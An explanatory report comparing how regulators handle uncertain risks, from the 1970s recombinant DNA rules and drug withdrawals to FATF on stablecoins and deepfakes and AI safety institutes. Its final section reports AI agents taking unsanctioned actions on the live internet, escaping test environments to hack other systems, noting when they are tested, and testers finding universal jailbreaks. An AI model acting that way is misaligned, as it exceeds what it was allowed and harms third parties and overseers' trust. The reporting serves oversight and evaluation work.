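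By then the technique had become much easier, because in 1972 a researcher had isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so that any two pieces cut with it can join. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues called on scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Nobody had fallen ill, so the group relied on a mechanism for harm and its own judgement. Berg and Singer recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists everywhere observed the pause.

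About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. One panel proposed an elaborate classification of experiments by hazard. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which panel members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit that they had very little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for participants to reflect properly on the odds.

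On the last morning they agreed that work should resume under safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. He had signed the 1974 call but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions. The next day an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

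In mid-1976 NIH issued guidelines that combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice at an open bench (P1) to a sealed unit with airlocks (P4). Biological containment had three levels, and the stricter two required strains so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A scientist who wanted to clone random pieces of primate DNA could use either a P4 laboratory with a weakened strain or a P3 laboratory with a strain that further tests had confirmed was weakened. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

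### False alarm or sound temporary rule

NIH had included a provision for amending the guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and new evidence came quickly. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 would not turn into an epidemic pathogen. The same year biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out. A bacterium that picked up a stretch of human DNA would therefore rarely make a working human protein, which was one step in the feared chain of events.

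NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. A few months later, NIH scientists published the most direct test. They had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

By 1995 researchers had run "literally millions" of experiments without incident, and the government no longer regulated most of them. Berg and Singer accept that those who had seen no risk were right, so the episode counts as a false alarm. The precautions cannot explain the lack of harm, because NIH removed them step by step and no harm followed. If three million experiments caused no harm, the true rate of harm is unlikely to exceed about one in a million. That rate is an average over the experiments people chose to run, so it is a poor guide to the risk of work with the most dangerous pathogens, which still requires high containment.

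Berg and Singer still defend the rules. NIH began strictly and loosened its requirements as knowledge grew, and they believe this openness helped scientists avoid restrictive national legislation. But the rules had drawbacks. Towns, states and Congress argued over the research for about five years, and in 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a British military laboratory for a secure enough room. The reasons the rules changed are also disputed. The history *Molecular Politics* treats the expert meetings at Falmouth and elsewhere as part of "the politics of risk assessment". The scientists who wanted looser rules did have an interest in the outcome, but the decades without harm make it unlikely that they were wrong about the risk.

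The pause is easy to defend. If an epidemic would have been a thousand times as bad as the delay, a 0.1% chance of one was enough to justify pausing. The same arithmetic would justify stopping almost any research, but Berg's group limited the pause to two kinds of experiment and called for a meeting early the next year to review it.

The guidelines are harder to defend in full. Some of the reassuring evidence was available in 1975, specialists accepted the conclusion in 1977, and NIH then took about eighteen months to act on it. The rules also slowed the research that could show whether they were necessary. As Fredrickson points out, the experiments that seemed most hazardous were the ones needed to find out.

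### Stablecoins

FATF had to judge a different kind of forecast after Facebook announced plans in June 2019 for a stablecoin called Libra. A stablecoin is a virtual asset whose issuer tries to hold its value steady, usually by tying it to the dollar. Regulators rushed to investigate the plan, according to Finextra's *Stablecoins pose AML threat*, and in October the G20 asked FATF to look into the money laundering risk.

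In its reply, FATF (2020) reasoned mainly from how stablecoins could come to be misused. Criminals prefer assets that are widely accepted and easy to exchange. Price swings had kept most people from using virtual assets for payments, but a stablecoin built into a messaging app with hundreds of millions of users would remove that obstacle. People could then pay one another directly from "unhosted" wallets, which they control themselves, with no company in between to check identities.

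The early cases gave the forecast little support. Launderers moved much smaller sums through virtual assets than through ordinary finance, and they had not abused stablecoins significantly more than other virtual assets. FATF examined the five largest existing stablecoins and two proposed ones, Libra and Telegram's Gram. It concluded that Recommendation 15 already covered them and needed no amendment. FATF promised guidance and another review by June 2021, urged governments to apply the existing rules, and agreed to help supervisors cooperate across borders. It also wanted governments to address the risks before a coin launched, because doing so afterwards would be harder.

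Neither proposed coin reached the public. Telegram had already abandoned Gram when FATF published its report in July 2020. Libra, by then renamed Diem, never overcame regulators' opposition, and its backers sold what was left of the project in early 2022.

The forecast came true, but through the growth of coins that already existed in 2020, chiefly Tether. The total value of stablecoins rose from roughly $10 billion in mid-2020 to $316 billion in October 2025. The main figure in FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) is a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit virtual asset transactions in 2025, or about $129 billion.

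The significance of that share depends on how much lawful business also uses stablecoins. TRM Labs, another tracing company, estimates that stablecoins make up 30% of all transaction volume on blockchains. If the two figures were comparable, a dollar moved in stablecoins would be about 12 times as likely to be illicit as a dollar moved in other virtual assets. The true ratio could be quite different because, as FATF warns, tracing companies classify transactions in different ways. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the small difference FATF saw in 2020.

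FATF also expected that the most popular coins would have a central issuer, and by mid-2025 about 90% of stablecoins did. This gives the authorities some control, since an issuer can freeze coins at a suspicious address. But FATF thinks the freezing of Tether coins in mid-2025 at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards may push sanctioned Iranians towards Dai, a stablecoin that nobody can freeze. Thieves can also move faster than investigators. North Korean hackers, who often convert stolen funds into stablecoins before cashing out, took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and FATF reported a few months later that only 3.8% had been recovered.

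FATF's decision not to amend its Recommendations in 2020 was reasonable for issuers and exchanges, since the existing text already covered them and the main difficulty was that many governments had not applied it. The decision looks weaker for direct transfers between unhosted wallets, which FATF had identified as a gap and on which its Recommendations still placed no explicit controls in 2026. Even after collecting 29 case studies from governments, FATF lacked good data on how common such transfers were. Better data should have come before a rule, which might have hurt people in countries with unstable currencies who use stablecoins to protect their savings, but six years was a long time to go without that data.

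### AI and deepfakes

FATF's next forecast was a "horizon scan" on AI and deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings made with AI to imitate real people. FATF agreed the scan at its Plenary of 22 to 24 October 2025 and published it that December (FATF, 2025).

FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes the scan as part of a "staged approach" to emerging technologies. At this stage FATF identifies the risks, explains them to governments and companies, and encourages both to respond within the existing Recommendations. Stronger steps can follow if further work shows a need. FATF has set no threshold for moving from one stage to the next, just as it has none for typologies.

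The evidence in the scan is of mixed quality. The best of it consists of cases that national authorities described:

- Criminals staged a video conference with deepfakes of senior executives and persuaded a company's chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. The authorities froze part of the money.
- Fraudsters made a fake news broadcast, with imitations of well-known presenters, to sell shares in a fraudulent company. They moved the proceeds into virtual asset wallets that they had opened by using deepfakes to pass identity checks.

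Like FATF's other cases, these cases show that a method works but not how common it is. The first is also a fraud against a company rather than money laundering.

The rest of the scan looks further ahead. Four scenarios describe AI systems that forge invoices to support a false paper trail, make many small purchases to disguise the source of money, run hundreds of bank accounts in other people's names, or advise on how to evade sanctions. FATF says several scenarios draw on real cases but does not say which. It also raises the possibility of fully automated laundering and of an AI with general, human-like reasoning, which it calls "still theoretical". AI agents that can carry out long series of online tasks already exist, so the small-purchases scenario depends more on whether criminals adopt them than on any scientific advance.

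The scan did not change any rules. FATF pointed to Recommendation 10, which requires companies to identify customers from reliable and independent information, and to Recommendation 15. This added little in practice. For example, Singapore's Ministry of Law sent pawnbrokers a notice, *FATF Publications*, that told them to keep their risk assessments up to date and reminded them of the checks they already had to make.

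FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud*, the next paper in the staged approach, appeared in February 2026 and had much firmer numbers. Of 176 jurisdictions assessors had reviewed, 156 named fraud as a major money laundering risk. Scam cases in Singapore had risen 61% in two years. But these figures cover all fraud and do not separate out the part that AI made possible. The paper again relied on existing standards, including recent ones that require countries to be able to suspend suspicious payments quickly. This is sensible because a rule that stops a fraudulent payment works whether a deepfake or an ordinary email fooled the victim.

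### Cost and reversibility

| Response | Main evidence at the time | Cost if the forecast was wrong | How the body could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mechanism and expert judgement | About seven months' delay to two kinds of experiment | A meeting already planned for early 1975 |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | The same | Secure laboratories and more than two years of slower research | Amendment by NIH |
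| FATF's stablecoin report, 2020 | Mechanism, plans for new coins and a few cases | Very little | No new rule to undo |
| FATF's horizon scan, 2025 | A few cases and many scenarios | Some needless extra checks | No new rule to undo |

FATF's responses imposed little burden, but the table omits the downside of waiting. A coin that millions of people hold is hard to recall, whereas a laboratory can run a postponed experiment a year later. By FATF's own reasoning about acting before launch, stablecoins needed the earlier response. Deepfake software is already widely available, so a pause would achieve little, and the useful precautions are better identity checks and payment controls. Banks can drop these if they prove unnecessary, although some honest customers will have failed the stricter checks in the meantime.

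The scientists also had advantages that FATF lacks. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and NIH could withhold money from those that ignored its rules. The researchers burdened by the rules also sat on the committees that reviewed them, and had every reason to press for looser ones. The customers and small companies burdened by FATF's rules have no vote in its Plenary. Repealing a FATF rule takes the same consensus as adopting one, so a single government could keep an outdated precaution in force. If FATF ever writes a rule based on a forecast, it should set a date on which the rule lapses unless members renew it.

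## Counts of late action and false alarms

Rofecoxib and the recombinant DNA rules are well known because people still argue about their timing, so they give little idea of how often regulators act late or needlessly. Estimating those rates requires counting cases selected by a fixed rule. Researchers have made several such counts, nearly all about drugs or environmental hazards.

### Withdrawn drugs

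Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) published the largest count of late action, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and journals for medicines that a company or regulator had taken off the market since 1950, and found 644. They excluded herbal and non-prescription products, purely commercial withdrawals and a few unusual cases, which left 462. For each drug, they looked up the year it was launched, the year someone first published a report of the side effect that led to its withdrawal, and the year the first country withdrew it. They also graded the best evidence available before the withdrawal.

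| Best evidence before the first withdrawal | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trial | 27 | 5.8% |
| Study of patient groups without randomisation | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning from mechanism, including animal studies | 56 | 12.1% |

The share for case reports is slightly too high because the grade also covers case-control studies, which compare people who have an illness with people who do not. The share fell from 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% of those launched in the 1990s. Case reports were the best evidence for nine (35%) of the 26 launched between 2000 and 2008.

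The median time from the first published report to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Part of that improvement comes from the method, because the search ended in 2014. A drug launched in 2000 was counted only if some country withdrew it within about 14 years, whereas a drug launched in 1960 had more than 50.

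Reports of harm now appear sooner after a drug's launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that the time between report and withdrawal has not consistently shortened. This suggests that a shortage of reports was not the main obstacle. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the delays to the difficulty of judging whether a drug caused an illness, and to regulators' inconsistent responses once they suspect that it did.

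*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* examined very serious side effects that an American network of doctors studied between 1997 and 2019. The FDA had added 13 warnings, six in the same year as the first published report and four in the next. The network picked cases that had attracted a lot of attention, so warnings about ordinary side effects may well have taken longer.

The six-year figure measures the time to the first withdrawal in any country, which can hide a much longer delay elsewhere. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), a smaller review by the same researchers, gives sibutramine as an example. Doctors reported serious heart problems in 2002, within a year of the drug's European approval, and Italy temporarily withdrew it. The review therefore records no delay, although the drug stayed on sale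 in much of Europe and in the United States until 2010.

Regulators also seem to disagree about which drugs to withdraw. Of the 462 drugs, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 (39%) in only one country. In those 179 cases, the one country may have overreacted, the others may have failed to act, or the drug may not have been sold anywhere else. Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on where each drug was approved, so the 39% is not a rate of disagreement. They also found that African countries withdrew about one drug each on average, compared with six in Europe. Weak monitoring is a likely cause, but some of those drugs may never have been sold in Africa.

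Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, replied that drugs launched before the reforms that followed thalidomide are weak evidence about the present system. He added that withdrawal is only one way of managing a risk, and that a fair account also needs figures on approvals and warnings. Both points are right, and the second matters more. Onakpoya and colleagues themselves cite a figure that less than 2% of FDA approvals between 1950 and 2011 ended in withdrawal.

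Some of the 462 withdrawals were probably also mistakes. If the best evidence against most of these drugs was a set of case reports, a few of the drugs must have been harmless, and it was not an error to wait a long time before withdrawing those. Doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, shows how this can happen. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists it among the popular drugs that left the American market. The manufacturer stopped selling it after lawsuits over suspected birth defects. Later studies did not support the suspicion, and in 2013, thirty years after the withdrawal, the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again.

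### The 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, compiled the best-known collection of late responses outside medicine. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. They included asbestos and mad cow disease. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked the writer of each study when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did or failed to do.

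Every case in the volume was one of late action or no action. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but judged none of them suitable. Critics of precaution could name dozens of such examples, so the second volume, published in 2013, included a chapter on them, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

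Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly from four works by writers who thought regulators overcautious. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a government had taken regulatory measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was absent. They consulted international expert reviews where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

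Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest again.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not appear to operate in people.
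- American regulators held back the irradiation of food, which kills bacteria, for about twenty years from the late 1960s.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was unsettled. The rest included scares on which no regulator had acted, cases in which the critic had looked at only one of several risks, and cases in which the precaution itself carried a danger. Banning nitrites in cured meat, for instance, would have reduced exposure to a suspected cause of cancer but increased the risk of botulism. American regulators instead cut the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the reaction that forms the suspect chemicals. Within about a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable levels of them.

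The swine flu programme shows that acting on a false alarm can be a sound decision. It began after 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccine. The epidemic of 1957 had cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the spending was justified as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 4%, ignoring side effects.

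By mid-December officials had 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, so they stopped the vaccinations after about 40 million people had received them. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials feared that distribution would take too long, since in 1957 doctors had given only a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. The objection was serious, but the advisory committee never properly debated it. By then a British team had also infected six volunteers with the virus and seen at most minor symptoms.

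### What four out of 88 can show

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms were no reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that they had called many highly uncertain risks "real". According to Cox, they treated cautious upper estimates as true values and unproven statistical associations as causes. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms.

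The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of European precaution, made a similar complaint in an article published by Cambridge Network. It called the 67% confidence level the authors' subjective judgement. It also accused them of treating the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an open question. But the chapter's text places the vaccine among the scares on which no regulator acted, and reports that large studies found no link with autism.

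The definition also excludes real damage. British parents had fewer children vaccinated because of that scare, although health officials kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving such cases out is reasonable when judging regulators, but it makes false alarms look less harmful than they are.

Four out of 88 is the share of critics' claims of false alarm that survived a strict test, so even if every classification were correct, it would not be the rate at which precautions prove needless. A better estimate would leave out the unsettled cases and take the four as a share of the four plus the roughly 29 real risks, which gives about 12%. If Cox were right about half of those 29, the figure would be above 20%, and higher still if some of the disputed risks proved harmless. Neither figure is reliable, since critics chose the cases and some of the real risks may have gone unregulated.

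The list is also incomplete. It omits the American rules on recombinant DNA, which seem to fit the definition. And two of its four cases, the extra maize and the vaccination campaign, did not restrict anyone's product, although critics of precaution mostly complain about restrictions.

### Newer counts and removed warnings

Recent studies of drugs follow Rawson's advice and start with every approved drug. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), followed all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024. The agency took at least one safety action on 130 of them (23%). According to a write-up in AJMC, the FDA or the manufacturer withdrew 1.4% of the drugs for safety reasons, 14.5% gained or extended a boxed warning, and 13.8% were the subject of a public safety message. A count of withdrawals alone would therefore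 miss most of these safety actions.

Doernberg and colleagues examined whether the 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers had made the agency act faster. Among drugs approved before the law took effect, 20.7% drew a safety action within five years of approval, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. Among drugs that drew an action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Because time was measured from approval, the drop could reflect a faster response to evidence, evidence that arrived sooner, or both.

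Bindel and Seifert counted 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. They classed 78 as withdrawn by the FDA and 88 as discontinued by the manufacturer, often for commercial reasons or no stated reason. The two groups are hard to separate. For example, Bindel and Seifert describe rofecoxib as banned by the FDA, although Merck withdrew it voluntarily.

Counts of reversed warnings are much smaller. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues (2024) found 65 new boxed warnings, 151 revised ones and nine removals in FDA records from January 2015 to January 2024. More than 400 drugs carry such a warning, according to The Regulatory Review's *Marketing Formerly Dangerous Drugs* (2022), so about one warning in 400 is removed each year. The count ends before the FDA decided to remove most of the boxed warning from hormone therapy,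 and the rate may have risen since.

*New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* tracked 37 targeted cancer drugs after approval and found that ten ended up with more boxed warnings than they started with and four with fewer.

Removing a warning does not always mean that it was wrong. The FDA removed the boxed warning about bone cancer from the osteoporosis drug teriparatide in 2020, but in 2021 it only moved the boxed warning on the heart drug propranolol to a less prominent part of the label. It removed the boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin because new trials showed that the risk, though still present, was lower than previously thought.

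Mistaken warnings can also last a long time. Regranex, a gel for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, carried a boxed warning about cancer deaths. *Safety of up to 140 Daily Applications*, a paper co-written by the head of the company that makes the gel, describes a 2011 follow-up in which the heaviest users had 2.4 times the cancer death rate of non-users, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.4. This was no longer clear evidence of harm, but a large harm was still possible. A later study of American veterans compared 6,429 users with the same number of similar non-users and found 197 cancer deaths among users and 206 among non-users. The FDA had the results by mid-2016 and removed the warning in 2018.

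### Three fields side by side

The table gives the same four dates for virtual assets, nuclear cases and drugs. The binding action is the strongest formal step the body took, or the manufacturer's withdrawal if that came first.

| Case | First credible report | First warning | Binding action | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assets | June 2011 | June 2014 | October 2018 | None |
| Stablecoins | June 2019 | July 2020 | None | None |
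| North Korea | 1992 | February 1993 | April 1993 | None |
| Iran, hidden imports and tests | August 2002 | November 2003 | February 2006 | File closed December 2015 |
| Syria | April 2008 | November 2008 | June 2011 | None |
| Iran, undeclared sites | 2018 | November 2019 | September 2026 | None |
| Rofecoxib | 2000 | April 2002 | September 2004 | None |
| Rosiglitazone, United States | May 2007 | 2007 | September 2010 | November 2013 |
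| Varenicline | Soon after May 2006 | 2008 | July 2009 | December 2016 |
| Sibutramine | 2002 | 2002 (Italy) | 2010 | None |

Ranking the bodies by these dates would be a mistake because the starting point is often a matter of choice. European regulators were worried enough about rosiglitazone in 2000 to ask for a long-term study, and counting from then would make the delay ten years instead of about three. In *A description of signals during the first 18 months*, the EMA's safety committee takes a median of 30 days to reach a decision, which looks very quick only because the count starts when a signal reaches the committee.

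The binding actions differ just as much. A withdrawal removes a drug from pharmacies, whereas FATF's amendment only obliged governments to start writing laws.

The reversals are more informative. The FDA's two reversals followed new trial evidence, whereas Iran's file was closed as part of a diplomatic bargain. FATF has reversed nothing, but nobody has tested its rules in a comparable way, so the lack of a reversal does not mean that a rule was justified.

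### Threats that never enter the counts

Most of these counts include only threats that somebody acted on, so they leave out the worst misses. Suppose that for every two of the 462 withdrawn drugs, there was one equally harmful drug that no country ever withdrew. The median delay for the whole group would then be 15 years instead of six, because its midpoint would fall where the slowest quarter of the withdrawn drugs begins.

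Hindsight biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Onakpoya and colleagues worked backwards from each withdrawal to the earliest published report of the side effect. At the time, that report was one among thousands, most of which led to nothing, and a regulator who withdrew every drug after its first bad report would have left few medicines on the market. Six years therefore overstates the avoidable delay for drugs whose early reports were weak, though it understates how long harmful drugs stay on sale.

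Harm that a body prevented is even harder to count. The review of obesity drugs excluded 11 products because their makers dropped them before any regulator approved them, though some of those may have been the system's best results. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, so it would not appear in a count of American withdrawals either.

False alarms are undercounted because few people have a motive to look for them. Regranex lost its warning because a company paid for years of work on a product it still wanted to sell. The maker of a cheap, unpatented drug would gain much less from such research, since its competitors would benefit too. Regulators are seldom blamed for leaving an unnecessary warning in place, and Rajendran and colleagues note that the FDA has no settled rules for removing one. The nine removals in nine years are therefore a minimum for the number of mistaken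 or exaggerated warnings, and the true number could be many times higher.

Researchers have proposed that the FDA say more clearly what data led it to impose a boxed warning, hold a public hearing before removing one, and publish its reasons afterwards, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Outsiders could then tell which warnings had been mistaken and which had only moved lower on the label, and could begin to count them.

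## The evidence AI safety institutes have and how they have acted on it

AI safety institutes are still too young for anyone to count their late actions and false alarms. Their record consists mainly of test results, along with one decision that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made about its own work. Much of the public evidence comes from AISI.

### What the tests can show

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task and record whether it succeeds. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which its American developer, Anthropic, had considered too dangerous for general release. In one test the model had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. No earlier model had completed the whole attack. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

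According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success like this shows that the model can do at least this much. It gives only a rough idea of how reliably the model can do it, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test also doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended company, because nobody was guarding the simulated network. CEPA, a Washington think tank, went further than the test supports when it described AISI's evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

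A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a success, because the evaluators may have given the model poor tools or too little time, and developers often limit what outsiders can see. A model may also detect a test and behave better than it would in use. In October 2026, AISI reported that the output of newer Claude models more often included statements that they were being tested.

Evaluators also test what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the code that other programs depend on, more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such comparisons depend heavily on who designed the simulation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model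 scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, which is closer to the harm itself. In the most careful uplift study on biology so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone between June and August 2025. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells (69% against 55%), but chance could explain each difference.

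So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI help had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a regulator could read the result as reassurance or as a warning.

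AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave a more worrying result. Non-experts using a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because people who can write a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. But a body that reacts to plans will act much earlier than one that waits for laboratory results. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results came out.

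Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model break its rules. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method that gets round a model's safeguards on many questions. For the trends report, they took about ten minutes to find one for the first model and more than seven hours for a second, released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase based on only two models. The testers eventually got round the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection still varied between companies, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

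A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to bypass will stop most amateurs but not a determined group, and one person who finds a method can share it. Safeguard tests are more useful for finding weaknesses that developers can fix. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. AISI's evidence led to these changes, although OpenAI made them by choice.

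Incident reports describe unplanned behaviour by models. They resemble doctors' case reports, except that a laboratory usually knows how many times it ran the test and can therefore calculate how often the behaviour occurred. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

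| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of its runs, but that figure is unreliable because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used what an earlier one had left online, and AISI traced most of the actions to a single line of activity. The figure is also a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which members of the public cannot do.

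### Access and powers in London, Washington and Brussels

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. The lack of this power mattered in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

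The Trump administration soon withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI had published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week of getting the model, so a 17-day gap is long enough to miss a release. Under nuclear safeguards, a government that kept inspectors out would give the IAEA's Board grounds to act, whereas AISI's loss of access had no legal consequence for anyone. An allied government had caused the loss, and no agreement between AISI and the companies could bind that government.

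The American institute has changed its name again since 2025 and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, or CAISSI. NIST, the US standards agency, now writes "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests that concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. That wording leans towards a rule-in standard, under which a body acts only on dangers that somebody has shown. The same office that tests American products also has the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

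CAISI's public reporting has narrowed. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The centre still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released six days after that article. It had assessed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. If the order stands as reported, outsiders can read the American government's tests of Chinese models but not its tests of the strongest American ones.

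Security agencies have meanwhile taken on more of the work. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, weeks after AI agents breached several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, has a key role in the framework. Its deputy director wants access to all models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House later refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

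Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking decisions as they did with drug warnings, when researchers could eventually compare the regulator's decision with published studies. If CAISI passes a dangerous model or holds up a harmless one, people outside government may never know.

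The European Commission has been able to restrict models and fine their providers since 2 August 2026, and it seems to be preparing to use those powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

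The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers begin when a company puts a model on the market, after the stage at which these incidents happened. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. It adds that it does not seek to impose requirements on them.

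International cooperation has so far been about testing methods. A network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, replaced "AI safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". It completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Unlike FATF, the network does not grade its members or list the countries that fall short.

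### The British institute's pause

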